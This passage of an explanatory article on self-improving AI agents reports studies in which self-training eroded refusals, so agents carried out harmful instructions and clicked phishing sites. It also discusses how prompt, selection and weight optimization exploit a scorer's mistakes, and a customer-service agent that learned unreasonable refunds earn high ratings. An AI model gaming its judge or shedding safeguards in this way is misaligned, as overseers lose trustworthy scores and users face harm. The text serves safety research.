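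Changes to the scaffold and changes to the weights can also come to depend on each other. The scaffold is adapted to the current model's behavior, and the model trains on records produced with a scaffold that may later change. Because both are optimized for the same score, they can settle on a combination that scores well on the test but fails when either part changes. Hebbar and colleagues call this "coupled co-evolutionary Goodhart" and list it as a limitation. Testing for it would require running the trained model in other scaffolds and the final scaffold with other models.

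### Safety lost through harmless training

A retrained model can become less safe even if its training data looks harmless. Shao and colleagues, who found that a workflow search made a model refuse fewer malicious requests, also tested three published methods of self-training:

- Absolute-Zero has one model invent coding problems and solve them, and checks the solutions by running the code.
- AgentGen has a model invent environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on attempts at those tasks.
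- SEAgent trains an agent to use a computer on tasks that get harder as it improves.

Shao and colleagues found that every Absolute-Zero and AgentGen model became less safe on the benchmarks they used. They also ran 200 steps of Absolute-Zero training themselves, tested the models every ten steps, and found that safety fell gradually. After training, SEAgent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

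The self-generated data contained no explicitly unsafe material. The coding exercises neither tested nor rewarded refusing harmful requests, so nothing in the training reinforced that behavior. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training may affect models only superficially and be easily lost. They cite earlier research in which ordinary fine-tuning also made models less safe, so the cause may be further training in general rather than the use of self-generated data. A comparison with the same amount of training on human-written coding problems would help separate the two explanations.

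Later safety training undid only part of the damage. It raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below the level before self-training. Shao and colleagues describe this safety training as lightweight, so more of it might restore more safety. The Absolute-Zero models started from base and coding versions of Qwen2.5 rather than finished assistants, so they may not show how much safety a finished assistant would lose.

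### Gaming through weights, selection and prompts

An outside judge keeps the model from retraining its own grader, but the loop can still exploit the judge's mistakes, as prompt and scaffold searches do. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares how this happens when optimization trains the weights, rewrites prompts, or selects the highest-scoring of several sampled answers. Selection changes neither the model nor its instructions.

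Wahi argues that a method's danger does not, in general, follow from how much it can change behavior, so weight training, which can change it the most, is not necessarily the most dangerous of the three. The danger depends on whether a method can produce the behavior that the scorer overrates. A model may change a great deal in ways the scorer judges correctly, while a small change may be enough to make an existing exploit much more common.

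Wahi illustrates this with a calculation for a model with five possible answers. True quality averages 0.31 at the start. In one case, the scorer overrates two rare, poor answers. A flexible method that can shift probability freely, which represents weight training, first raises true quality to 0.67, but stronger optimization lowers it to 0.40. With selection, true quality peaks at 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10 as the number of samples grows. A more restricted method, which represents prompt changes, ends at 0.60 because it can't put all the probability on the answer that the scorer overrates most.

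In the other case, the scorer overrates a worthless answer that the model already gives half the time. Here the restricted method does badly too, with its measured score rising from 0.75 to 0.87 while true quality falls to 0.04. These are calculations on invented numbers, not experiments with language models, but they are enough to refute a universal ranking. Wahi also cites a 2026 study in which reinforcement learning found more loopholes than methods that left the weights alone. The gap was 25-fold in one social media example, but Wahi cautions against applying that figure elsewhere.

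The methods also need different limits. Weight training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities. Choosing the best of n samples has a built-in limit, since the divergence can't exceed

log n − (n − 1)/n

or about 0.81 for five samples. A limit on the length of a prompt gives no comparable guarantee, because one short instruction can change behavior completely.

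Many systems combine all three methods, and an exploit can pass from one to the next. A prompt may make the exploit more common, selection may then return it more often, and training on the selected answers can build it into the model's weights, where it would remain even if the prompt were removed.

### Inspecting and undoing a change

A person can read a scaffold edit but may still not see what it does, as with GEPA's note template. Weights are much harder to interpret. SEAL's self-edits are readable, but the Absolute-Zero results suggest that reading the training data is not enough to predict a model's behavior. Changes in an agent's memory can be easier to trace. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a customer-service agent suddenly became less safe by round 60. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate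 refunds with high ratings.

An engineer can usually undo a weight update completely by restoring a saved copy of the model. In a self-rewarding loop, this also restores the earlier judge, because the model judges its own outputs. SEAL and SIA use LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so removing the additions restores the earlier model. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every self-modification, marking versions known to be safe, and running safety tests before an update goes into use.

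Undoing only the harmful part of a weight update is much harder. An engineer can put a deleted safety rule back into a scaffold and keep its new tools. A weight update has no separate line for refusals, and the same change may have both improved coding and weakened caution. This is more like one gene with two effects than two neighboring genes. The four-scaffold test, which separates the effects of a retry loop from those of a missing log line, has no simple equivalent for two effects of one training run.

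### What later agents inherit, and how fast the loops run

A change to the weights affects every agent that uses the model, whatever its scaffold. If training makes the model less likely to refuse, all of those agents start with a weaker safeguard. Replacing the model removes the change, unless the replacement learned from the old model's outputs. Flaws in a scaffold affect only the agents that use it, but they remain when someone replaces the model, as So and colleagues found when they ran eroded scaffolds with Qwen3-30B.

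When a loop changes both the scaffold and the model's weights, either can hide a loss in the other. Strict rules in the scaffold might keep the agent safe while training makes the model less careful. Removing the rules later would then do more harm than removing them at the start. Hebbar and colleagues report how well SIA's agents performed their tasks, which would not reveal such a loss.

Ren and colleagues consider weight updates slower but better suited to consolidating skills that apply across many tasks. However, running an agent on long tasks can take longer than updating the weights of a small model. One round of SEAL trained and tested 750 copies of a small model in about six hours on two H100 processors, while the Darwin Gödel Machine needed about two weeks for 80 rounds on SWE-bench without training any model. Training a large model is far more demanding, and it requires access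 to the weights, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not release for their leading models. A scaffold search can use those models without access to their weights.
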